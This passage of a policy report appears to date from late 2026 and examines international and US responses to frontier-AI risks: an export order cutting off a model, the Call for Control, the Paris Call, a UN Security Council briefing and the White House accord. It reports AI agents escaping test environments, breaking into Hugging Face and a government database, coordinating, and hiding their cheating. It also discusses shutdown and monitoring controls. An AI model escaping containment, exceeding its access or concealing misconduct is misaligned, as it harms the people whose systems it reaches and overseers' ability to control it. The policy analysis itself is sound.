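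The EU's gigafactory tender opened the month after the order. It involves the most public money of any policy in this group, but von der Leyen had promoted the idea at the Paris summit 16 months before the order. The money also depends on the EU and its members choosing projects and signing contracts. The later European plans for computing capacity and technological sovereignty are still mostly targets.

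In Britain the clearest changes were in policy rather than spending. They included the talks over AISI's access to new models and the proposed powers to inspect foreign developers, but neither would keep a model running if the United States ordered it shut off. In *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, Saran (2026) argued that Britain could not rely on allies and needed better funding for start-ups and more of its own technology, from hardware to applications. That could reduce Britain's dependence over many years, but nobody has committed to paying for it.

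A cheaper response is to prepare for an interruption. HSF Kramer advises companies to review their contracts and contingency plans in case they suddenly lose access to an important model. A hospital could keep a second model ready, perhaps an open-weight one on its own servers, and test every few months that its staff can switch. The second model wouldn't be the best available, but it would keep the hospital's appointment system working.

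Anthropic has also changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, which HSF Kramer presumes was an effort to comply with the order. If the company can reliably identify foreigners, it could respond to a second order by cutting off only them. That could leave foreign users worse off. In June American customers lost access too and had good reason to press for its return, but after a second order foreign governments might have to press for it without their support.

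### What allies could reasonably object to

Countries worried about cross-border risk had been asking the United States to take dangerous models seriously, but they objected when it did so in June. The allies could consistently want both safer models and a reliable supply, but they could not expect Washington to keep every model available whatever it discovered. They had a much better complaint about how Washington acted, because it gave them no notice, no reasons and no part in the decision.

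The government's best defence is that it could not safely wait. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown officials a serious weakness, and that the administration asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model. He said Anthropic refused, and that the export order was a last resort. The partner was Amazon, which had little reason to invent a problem because it invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Consulting a dozen allies might have taken days and spread knowledge of the weakness. Congress had also given the government no power designed to suspend a dangerous model, and Just Security accepts that one-off private orders may be the only option until there are broader safety rules.

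If the weakness was as serious as Sacks said, this is a good reason for acting fast. Anthropic disputes that it was that serious. The company said that on 12 June it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and its later tests found that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same results. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this conclusion, but the government has published no evidence against it and reportedly planned no similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. If a Chinese model could produce the same results, then keeping Fable from foreign users, such as a Portuguese hospital, protected nobody.

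The defence also doesn't explain why the order depended on nationality. An attacker in Ohio can break into a hospital in Lisbon as easily as one in Oslo can. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, it could have obeyed the order and still left an American attacker with access. A rule restricting the dangerous ability for every user would have reduced the risk to both Americans and foreigners. The department probably used nationality because export law let it restrict foreigners' access, which is a good reason to write a better law.

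Anthropic does not oppose such a law. Days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment finds unacceptable risks, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The dispute was therefore narrower than a disagreement over whether to put safety or growth first.

A better process would have begun with published criteria. Since the order, Anthropic has started drafting some with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft criteria are how much a bypass adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it, and how easily others could find it. Companies shouldn't set the standard for recalling their own models, but a government could start from these four questions and have its testing institute answer them.

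On 12 June, officials could have sent the report in confidence to CAISI and AISI, since both knew Fable's safeguards. They could have tried to reproduce the problem over the weekend. Fable already passed blocked requests to an older model, so Anthropic could meanwhile have sent all cybersecurity requests to that model and left the nurse's summaries unaffected. Allied governments would have received a short warning, without the technical details, before any wider shutdown.

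If the institutes had confirmed a serious danger, the government could have suspended the model for both Americans and foreigners. It could have given the company written reasons and set the suspension to expire after perhaps two weeks unless officials justified an extension. It could also have based exemptions on need as well as nationality. The second letter showed that the department could exempt named organisations, and a list that included an American power company could also have included a Canadian one, especially as the two countries' grids are connected.

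Such a process would have taken a weekend, which could be too long in a real emergency. The government should therefore keep the power to switch a model off first, provided that it explains why within days. A permanent review agency would make this easier, but US officials could have phoned their counterparts in London, Ottawa and Brussels that Friday without one.

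## The calls for control of frontier AI in September and November 2026

The US government cut off two models in June because it feared that people would misuse them. A month later, AI agents broke into another company's systems without anyone telling them to, which is much closer to the loss of control that the Bletchley signatories had worried about. Two joint texts followed, and the United States joined neither. Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in New York on 21 September 2026, and France gathered signatures for the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Call for Control made stronger demands than the Paris Call, but mostly of people other than the leaders behind it. The Paris signatories included some of the companies whose models had caused the alarm.

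### What had gone wrong by September

In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating internally escaped their closed test environments and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also been involved in an incident in May. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models had reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests.

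Just as the General Assembly opened, the UN's scientific panel published an account of how the OpenAI agents had coordinated with each other, the Center on International Cooperation reports. On 23 September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

The known harm was unauthorised access to computers, which is far short of a catastrophe, but it was alarming partly because so much of it happened during tests. Governments had spent three years asking developers to test models before release, and such testing protects outsiders only if the model stays inside the test. Australia had more expertise than most countries, and its institute had helped to run one of the testing network's hacking exercises, yet an agent still got into a government database.

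AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's annual debate that month, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Four years earlier, five delegations had mentioned it.

### Who joined the Call for Control

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched their appeal for control of frontier AI at UN headquarters, and Secretary-General Guterres welcomed it, according to Emarat Al Youm's *ترحيب أممي بمبادرة ضبط نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). The Finnish presidency announced in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) that 22 leaders from 20 countries had signed. Two of them signed for Finland, and Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. By the next day the number of countries had risen to 21, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

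The signatories were more varied than the usual supporters of AI safety. They included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and the Netherlands, but also Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. They also included members of both superpowers' groups. Kazakhstan had helped to found China's new AI organisation two months earlier, and Singapore belongs to the US-led Pax Silica.

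On 22 September, the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were still not on the list of signatories. The American and Chinese governments together have authority over nearly all frontier developers. Of the signatories, the European Commission had the most direct power over those companies, because it had gained the authority to fine them under the AI Act seven weeks earlier.

### What the signatories asked for

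The Call is less than a page long. The version that the Finnish presidency published, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), has three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety procedures. These should include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, with enough access for the evaluators to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region can get scientific expertise and evaluations they trust.
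3. UN members should build on existing bodies and "explore creating an international institution". It would be able to set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

The demand for mandatory testing drew the most attention, but it is ambiguous because the signatories addressed it to companies. A company can require its own staff to carry out tests, but only a government can make testing compulsory for the company itself. Leaders who wanted a legal duty could have promised to introduce one in their own countries, but none did so in this text.

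Testing before release would also have done little about the July incident, which happened inside a test. Hugging Face needed a more secure test environment and a quick way to stop the agents. The wording about access is more useful, because outside testers can miss a great deal if they see only the finished product.

The demand for shared incident reports is closer to what Australia needed. Through a common system, a health ministry in Canberra or Nairobi could learn what to look for soon after the first victim notices a problem. The signatories did not say who should report, how quickly or to whom.

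### How a capability threshold might work

The proposed institution is the most ambitious part of the Call, but the signatories described it in half a sentence. For example, governments might agree on a threshold of a model that can carry out a complete attack on a well-defended hospital network without human help. A Californian developer might then find in tests that its unreleased model can do this.

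Somebody would first have to report the result to the institution. The process would stop there if the developer had no duty to report or its government forbade it to. Other testers would then need to confirm the result, which is difficult. Members of the testing network at first scored the same model differently. A developer that wanted to launch could easily dispute a finding close to the threshold.

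If the testers agreed, the institution would call a meeting of states. The Call would give that meeting no power to stop a release, but the states could ask the developer to wait or advise hospitals to strengthen their defences. Even a week's warning would help Portugal or Kenya, which might now learn about such a model from the launch announcement.

The signatories agreed to explore the idea of the institution, but they have not yet agreed that it should exist. As a smaller first step, the UN's scientific panel could propose a few thresholds and describe how to measure them, as long as it did not tell governments what to do about them. This would need no new treaty, and it would show how far apart governments are.

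### The Security Council meeting

France held the Security Council's presidency in September 2026 and called a meeting on AI for 23 September, chaired by its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot. Britain had held the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States called another in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The 2026 meeting was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including the loss of human control.

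The Council deals with international peace and security, so France had to explain why AI belonged there. It argued that AI gives more people access to expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry that has both peaceful and harmful uses. Barrot also said that AI's abilities should grow no faster than people's capacity to understand, assess and control the risks. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports that he urged countries to write common rules within the UN and set up a global governance mechanism. The British foreign secretary, Miliband, whose own government had not yet passed a law on frontier models, told the Council that countries would get AI's great benefits only once regulation was in place.

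Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, was the bluntest of the four invited speakers. He said the agents "took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human" and had changed their answers to hide their cheating. He acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had validated the evidence. He also rejected the companies' claim that competition keeps them from slowing down. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he said, according to Stanciuc. Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared reporting system, and international agreements that promote technical ways of making AI safe by design.

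The three company heads also wanted governments to do more, though they emphasised different things. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises their proposals:

- Sam Altman of OpenAI said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align, monitor and secure them. He asked for common standards for measuring abilities and risks, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for warning governments and operators of critical infrastructure.
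- Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments, common tests, and a notification system for incidents that matter to global security.
- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, whose company was the victim in July, suggested making developers share full records of what their agents did. He saw the greatest danger in powerful AI being in too few hands, and recommended more open-source tools.

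Altman's condition is strict, and OpenAI's agents had escaped from an OpenAI test two months earlier. He could reply that the accident is why he wants standards. He told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). But neither he nor Amodei needed a Council decision to improve their own test environments, so on that narrow point Bengio was right that the companies had a choice.

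China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation on AI risks, with the UN as the main channel. He also said that every country has the right to choose its own AI technology, and criticised exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides, according to 东南网's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). This criticism was apparently aimed at Pax Silica, which he did not name. Fu invited more countries to join the new organisation in Shanghai, which some of its critics would also describe as exclusive.

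Russia's representative wanted each country to decide its own controls, and wanted international talks to be between governments and based on consensus. The US speaker, Michael Kratsios, again opposed global governance, so Russia was closer to the United States than France was on who should make the rules.

The meeting was a briefing, so nobody had to vote. Any of the five permanent members can veto a binding resolution, and their speeches give little reason to expect that one will pass. Speakers agreed much more about incidents. Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Delangue all wanted incidents to be better reported or disclosed, and China supported cooperation on emergencies.

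### Counting the Paris signatures

President Macron brought together about 50 leaders, company heads and experts on 9 November, some in Paris and others by video. Early reports said that six countries and ten companies had signed the resulting declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated the same day, gives the same numbers, adds four civil-society signatories, and describes the list as still open and being updated.

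The Dutch government posted a newer list on the morning of 10 November, with nine countries and nine companies. It adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone to Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. Sakana AI, a Japanese developer on the Canadian list, is missing from the Dutch one without explanation. It may have withdrawn, or the Dutch may have left it out by mistake. Nine of each is the best count for 10 November, and it could have changed since.

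Five of the nine countries had already signed the Call for Control. Germany, Australia and the European Commission had also signed it but are not on the Paris list. Britain is a new signatory, and it signed without the United States, although the two countries had made the same choice on the last two summit declarations.

The published versions also differ by one important word, "verification". The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch copy include it among the subjects on which the signatories urgently want results, but the Canadian version leaves it out. The difference has little practical effect, because none of the commitments that follow explains how verification would work.

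### The Paris Call clause by clause

The declaration has three parts, on common evaluation, accountability and information sharing. The table sets the main promises beside the words that limit them.

| Subject | What the signatories promise | Limiting words |
|---|---|---|
| Common evaluation | A shared framework for testing models and managing risk | "building on existing frameworks" |
| Publishing results | Findings in a standard format and a public repository | Only "non-sensitive" findings; the repository "could encompass" test methods and results |
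| Safety standards | "Strict compliance", with independent evaluation | Only standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise |
| Outside testing | Developers support independent evaluators | "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk"; "consistent with existing practices" |
| Shutdown | Developers can halt a model, even during training and internal use | Only operations "within their control" |
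| Damage across borders | Governments "recognize the need" for clear legal responsibility | No promise to change any law |
| Incident alerts | Signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information | "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |
| Whistleblowers | Governments offer secure, confidential channels | Concerns must rest on "reasonable grounds" |

The planned common evaluation framework covers cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The summit declarations after Seoul had avoided most of these subjects. Publishing results in a standard format would be useful even without the rest, because an official in Freetown could compare two models without having to work out whether their developers had measured the same thing. But the declaration doesn't say who decides which results are sensitive. If each developer decides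 for itself, it could easily label an embarrassing result as sensitive.

**Accountability.** Strict compliance with safety standards depends on a national authority having set some. In the EU, the AI Act and its code of practice already set many such standards. Britain and Japan have no comparable rules for frontier models, so companies there would have little to comply with. The declaration also doesn't specify which country's standards apply when a Californian company sells a model in Norway.

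The promise on outside testing has so many qualifications that a developer could keep it without changing anything. A company that already shows its models to one friendly evaluator for a few days could cite that as an existing practice, and refuse a second evaluator by saying that more testing would not be appropriate. Some flexibility is reasonable, because a minor update doesn't need as much scrutiny as a new frontier model, but the phrase about proportion would have been enough to allow for that.

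The shutdown clause is the best in the declaration. It explicitly covers training and internal use, which the Call for Control's demand for pre-release testing does not. The July incident began during internal use. The clause's only significant limit is sensible, since a developer can't switch off an open-weight model that somebody else has downloaded. The signatories acknowledge the risk of "abliteration", which means altering such a model to remove its safeguards, but go no further. The clause also requires developers to be able to stop a model, but doesn't specify when they must do so. A company that hoped to learn more from a test, or feared losing a week's work, might wait too long.

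The lines on cross-border damage could eventually matter to anyone whose systems an AI agent breaks into from abroad. At present, a victim in Sierra Leone might have to work out whether to sue the developer or the company running the agent, or whether there is anyone to sue. The signatories want clearer law on this, partly to give AI companies legal certainty, but they don't set a rule or name a court.

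**Incident alerts.** The wording is weakest here, although almost everyone at the Security Council had wanted something on the subject. The signatories call rapid alert systems essential, but agree only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help and how far it should reach. Governments may have hesitated because a report about a serious flaw can show attackers how to exploit it, and some will not want to tell nine governments at once. That is a reason to restrict who receives the details, but exchanging contact names and telephone numbers would have carried almost no risk.

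The whistleblower clause is firmer because governments "commit" to offering channels for employees to raise concerns without fear of retaliation. Britain could start by strengthening its own protection for whistleblowers, which a parliamentary committee had just found weak.

### How the two texts compare

| | Call for Control | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 21 September 2026 | 9 November 2026 |
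| Companies among the signatories | None | Nine |
| Legally binding | No | No |
| Deadlines | None | None |
| Testing by outsiders | Companies should provide for it | Companies support it "where appropriate" |
| Who would check | Possibly a new international institution | National authorities |
| Penalties | None | None |

The Call for Control proposes stronger measures than the Paris text. Its signatories ask for mandatory testing and raise the possibility of international verification, while the Paris signatories leave oversight to national authorities. But the leaders who signed in September told companies, governments and the UN what to do without promising to do any particular part of it themselves by a given time. The Paris signatories made promises about their own conduct, so an ally can ask OpenAI next year whether it has a working shutdown mechanism for internal tests. It would be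 harder to hold a September signatory such as Iceland responsible if the UN has no new institution.

The missing deadlines are a worse defect than the lack of legal force. The companies' promises in Seoul were also voluntary, but outsiders could check whether the companies had published anything, and the EU's code of practice sets reporting deadlines measured in days. The Paris signatories wrote of the urgency of "tangible and immediate results" but did not specify any result that anyone must produce by a set date.

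Suppose an agent from a signatory company escapes in March 2027 and enters a Freetown hospital's records system. Under the Paris Call, the developer should be able to stop the agent. Sierra Leone could remind the company and the other governments that they have said they value timely information, but it would have no agreed contact, no right to see the company's records and no clear route to compensation. Although Portugal did not sign, a hospital in Lisbon might fare better if the AI Act's reporting duty covers the model involved.

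### American companies without their government

Four of the nine companies on the Dutch list are American: Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but his government did not sign. Google, Meta and China did not sign either.

For an ally, the companies' signatures have some advantages over Washington's, because OpenAI knows what its agents are doing long before the Treasury does and can stop them without asking Congress. The companies also had practical reasons to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic were answering the European Commission's questions about their break-outs, and both had already agreed to the EU's code of practice, so much of the Paris text added little to their existing commitments. Gizmodo reported that they had also called for an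 international AI watchdog. Common standards would spare them from having to satisfy each country separately.

But a company can't guarantee something its government may forbid. After the June order, Anthropic made specific promises only to the American government. If that government told Anthropic to keep a flaw secret for a month, the Paris Call would give the company no legal basis for warning anyone else. The Call also contains nothing to prevent another order like the one in June.

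Under the text, national authorities would set or recognise the standards, so the United States could name its own and did not have to accept foreign rules. The administration probably disliked the text's general direction. The New Delhi declaration, which it signed, contained nothing about loss of control or governance, while the Paris signatories wanted a predictable regulatory framework and accountability under official oversight. Bessent was present, so a senior American official still heard what allies wanted, but such consultation is the weakest response a growth-first government can offer.

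The governments could not easily make up for the absence of Google and Meta. Google builds some of the most capable models, so an alert system without it would miss many possible incidents. Its refusal is harder to interpret than Meta's because Google, unlike Meta, signed the EU code. Staying out saves a company little money, but it avoids the risk of being accused later of breaking a promise.

### The critics and the signatories' reply

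CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Call has no real enforcement power. Stanciuc also points out that it sets no shared risk limits, levels of danger beyond which every developer would have to stop. Two companies could therefore get the same alarming test result, and one could launch while the other waited, without either breaking its promise.

Macron defended the meeting's results, saying that everyone had made commitments on three priorities: independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models, better sharing of alerts after serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers. He wanted "the commitment of each" participant to guarantee safety. His account overstates what he obtained, because some participants, including the United States, did not sign, and the developers promised independent evaluation only where appropriate.

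He has a reasonable case for starting with volunteers. A treaty with risk limits would have taken years, and the companies would probably not have signed it in November. Safety campaigners were divided. LawZero, which Bengio leads, supported the declaration six weeks after he had told the Security Council that the companies had no convincing technical solutions. Bengio may have thought that a weak promise on the record was better than none. That seems right for the shutdown clause but is less convincing for incident alerts, where a list of contacts would have required almost nothing of the signatories.

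The signatories could still fix some of this without renegotiating the text. Each government and company could name a contact for serious incidents by a fixed date. Developers could publish which outside evaluators had tested each new frontier model, for how long and with what access. Readers could then judge whether developers were using the words "where appropriate" to avoid outside testing altogether.

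Britain's G20 plan for 2027, described in Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026), would put control of frontier AI before the United States, China and India together. The Call for Control has also had some influence at the UN. Finland's transport and communications minister, Lulu Ranne, said that the Barbados summit of 23 November had heeded it, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. Guterres gave governments a year to finish the framework he requested at the summit, but neither group of signatories had set itself a deadline.

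## The American response of September 2026, at home and with China

The heads of the leading American AI companies asked for slower development nine days before Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control. President Trump rejected both a slowdown and international oversight. By the end of September, though, his government had agreed with China to set up an incident channel, and six companies had signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. America's allies are not party to either agreement.

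### The companies' proposal

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive asked AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) to slow the rate at which they improve their models. AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next generation of AI, and he feared that this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The July break-in at Hugging Face had done little economic damage, but he also worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents behaving the same way could take over the entire internet.

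Amodei's case for slowing down doesn't depend on the date in that forecast, which is a worry rather than a measurement. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. They can learn a lot from today's models, so he believes an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had, but he did not ask anyone to stop training models.

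His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
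3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to only the first of the three steps. The slowing comes in the other two, which depend on competitors and governments. Amodei noted that some kinds of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support, probably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on.

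Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, all endorsed the essay within nine hours, though Hassabis added that the details needed work (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Altman also promised that OpenAI would give outside evaluators access (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). OpenAI had already said in August that it would slow work on its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. But none of the endorsements included a figure for how much a company would slow down.

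Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, asked for a national law that would require tests of frontier models and allow unsafe ones to be blocked. She also wanted the government to stop sales of the most advanced chips to China. The testing law would help people in other countries too, because a hospital in Lisbon generally buys the same model as one in Boston.

Critics questioned the companies' motives. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei's plan would stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, their call for a slowdown was a bid for favourable regulation or an election stunt. Karpf (2026) agreed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial competition was dangerous, but doubted that the industry should police itself,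 least of all under the company that was winning.

Sacks's challenge was partly fair, since a company needs nobody's permission to delay its own model. But it is less fair to expect one company to keep delaying while its customers move to a rival, which is why Amodei wanted a joint limit. He also accepted that democracies could slow down only by as much as their companies led China's, writing that Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them.

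### Trump's reasons for refusing

Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, reports that Trump answered on social media that the threat to humanity was a "hoax" and that the only safeguard AI needed was a president with a high IQ. Trump also wrote about his administration's criminal and regulatory power over AI companies and singled out Amodei.

In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, he compared people who fear AI to those who had warned about global warming, and said he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution". He called international oversight a "globalist scheme" to control the technology. In *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, Borenstein and Peltz (2026) connect his refusal with the race against China.

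The point about growth is the strongest of these. If AI can cure diseases, delaying it also harms people, and Amodei wrote that his father had died of an illness that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Calling the danger a hoax is much harder to defend, because three months earlier Trump's own Commerce Department had considered one model dangerous enough to justify cutting off every foreign user.

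Trump had some support in the industry from Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who called the fears overblown. Nvidia sells AI chips, and its customers would need fewer of them if development slowed.

### Kratsios at the Security Council

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, presented the American position more diplomatically to the Security Council the next day. He said that worries about controlling AI did not justify a pause in developing it, or new international bodies to hold it back. He accepted dialogue but said it must not "drift toward global governance", as quoted by the Center on International Cooperation. He told allies and partners that the United States wanted them to share in the benefits.

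The word "drift" matters because nobody at the meeting had proposed a world regulator that could overrule Washington. His reasoning, taken together with his argument in New Delhi that governance should be local, seems to be roughly as follows. An international body would mostly regulate American companies, while most of its members would build no frontier models and some would be America's rivals. It could also gain power in small steps. Governments might first agree on what an incident is, then on how to test a model, and later refuse to buy models that had not passed. No single step would look like a transfer of power, so a government that wants to keep control has to object early.

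This fear is reasonable. The EU's voluntary code of practice already puts legal pressure on companies that don't sign it, and the UN dialogue's "common understandings" of 2027 could become purchasing conditions.

His argument is weaker where the harm crosses a border. A country can decide how its schools use AI, but Australia, whose health database an OpenAI agent had entered, cannot make local rules for a test in San Francisco.

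The states that favour common rules made much the same point. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said the company heads were right to warn that "it cannot be left to them to prevent disaster from befalling the world". 尚 and 谭 report that he also wanted governments to make AI companies more transparent and to improve defences against AI accidents. Britain wants its G20 presidency in 2027 to produce a single set of global standards.

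Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, compared AI with the atom, which countries had to regulate to get the most out of it and avoid the worst. The comparison helps his case in one respect, because the United States itself promoted an international nuclear agency in the 1950s, partly so that other countries could have civilian nuclear power under inspection. But inspectors would find it much harder to count copies of a model than fuel rods.

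Countries can also share standards without sharing a government. They license their own pilots and inspect their own airlines under shared aviation rules, and few people regard this as a loss of independence. Kratsios could answer that aviation rules followed decades of experience with aircraft, while nobody yet knows how to test an AI agent reliably. That is a good reason to keep early standards modest, but it doesn't explain why a government should refuse to help write them.

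### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Two days after the Council meeting, Trump and President Xi Jinping ended a summit in Washington with an agreement on AI. Before the talks, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave "Super Intelligence", his new name for AI, "exactly where it is", and that China agreed. Xi sounded more cautious, saying both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

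Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, saw the contrast as a sign of how isolated the American position had become. The United States was isolated in tone, but the gap between its commitments and China's was smaller, because China had not signed the Call for Control either.

According to AFP, the White House fact sheet of 25 September contains two main items on AI. The United States and China established a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, describes the Chinese Foreign Ministry's statement of the following day as one page long and "light on details". Like the fact sheet, the statement covered an incident mechanism and a November dialogue.

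Neither AFP nor Wu reports any of the details that an incident channel needs in order to work:

- **A trigger.** There is no definition of an incident. Before the summit the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had spoken of incidents that could affect national security, which might leave out an attack on a single hospital or bank.
- **Operators.** Neither government has named the office that would place or answer a call.
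- **A response time.** An agent can do a great deal in an hour, and July's agents were active for five days.
- **Contents.** It is unclear whether a government must hand over technical records or may simply say that something has gone wrong.

Suppose an American company's agent escapes from a test and gets into the control system of a Chinese port. Officials in Beijing see an intrusion from American servers and have to decide whether it is an attack. They could learn from a prompt call that the intrusion was an accident and how to recognise the agent's traffic, and then block it without striking back.

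For this to work, the company would have to notice the escape and tell its own government. American officials would have to admit it to a rival, and Chinese officials would have to believe them, although a government that had ordered an attack might give the same explanation. Records of what the agent had done, like those Hugging Face's Delangue wanted developers to share, would make the explanation more convincing. But the company would want to remove trade secrets from them, and American officials might not want Beijing to learn how capable the model was. The two governments would do better to agree on what to share before the first emergency.

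By early December, neither government seems to have announced that the November exchange had taken place. Officials often hold talks in private, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that it didn't. The leaders had also planned to meet at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November and at the G20 summit in Florida in mid-December. The Shenzhen summit does not appear to have added any published detail about the channel.

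The channel's future also depends on parts of the relationship that have little to do with AI. At the same summit the leaders extended their trade truce by only two months. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, thought the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management was an attempt to keep relations stable for longer than personal diplomacy can. The two countries also planned a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. If another tariff dispute led either side to suspend contacts, an AI channel with no agreed rules would be easy to drop.

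### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control and audit that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

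1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training as well as use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
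4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though it states that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei told reporters it was "a start". Sacks welcomed it as a sign that the companies were accepting responsibility.

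Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies had already adopted several of these practices. Those practices did not prevent the July incident, so the outside auditor and the board committee are the more valuable parts. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is accurate, executives might also have dismissed warnings from a second internal team, but a board committee would at least have received them.

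The original accord had no deadlines, but the administration later added some. On 3 December the White House said the six companies had agreed to form their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before anyone has settled what the auditors should check against. The companies may want the auditors' help with the standards, but a company could also pick an auditor whose methods it likes and then argue for standards to match.

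A company that misses either date faces no legal penalty. It might still hesitate to offend this administration, which had cut off Anthropic's models in June and had just reminded the industry of its powers. Such pressure can work quickly, but it makes enforcement depend on the president's mood. A company on good terms with the White House could probably miss a deadline with few consequences.

Anthropic has gone somewhat further than the accord requires. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. It also outlines a possible law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. The administration has adopted something close to the auditing but left out the speed limits.

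### What allies can get from arrangements they are not part of

The accord, as Mascellino, Basu and Deutscher describe it, gives foreign governments no role and no copies of the audits. The audit reports go to a committee of each company's own board, and even American officials have no stated right to see them.

Allies could still benefit indirectly. If the controls prevent an agent from escaping in California, they also protect the computers in Canberra that it might have reached. The accord also covers Google and Meta, which did not join the Paris Call six weeks later. Japan and South Korea would have more to fear than most countries if China mistook an American accident for an attack, so the incident channel may benefit them considerably even if no one ever uses it to contact them.

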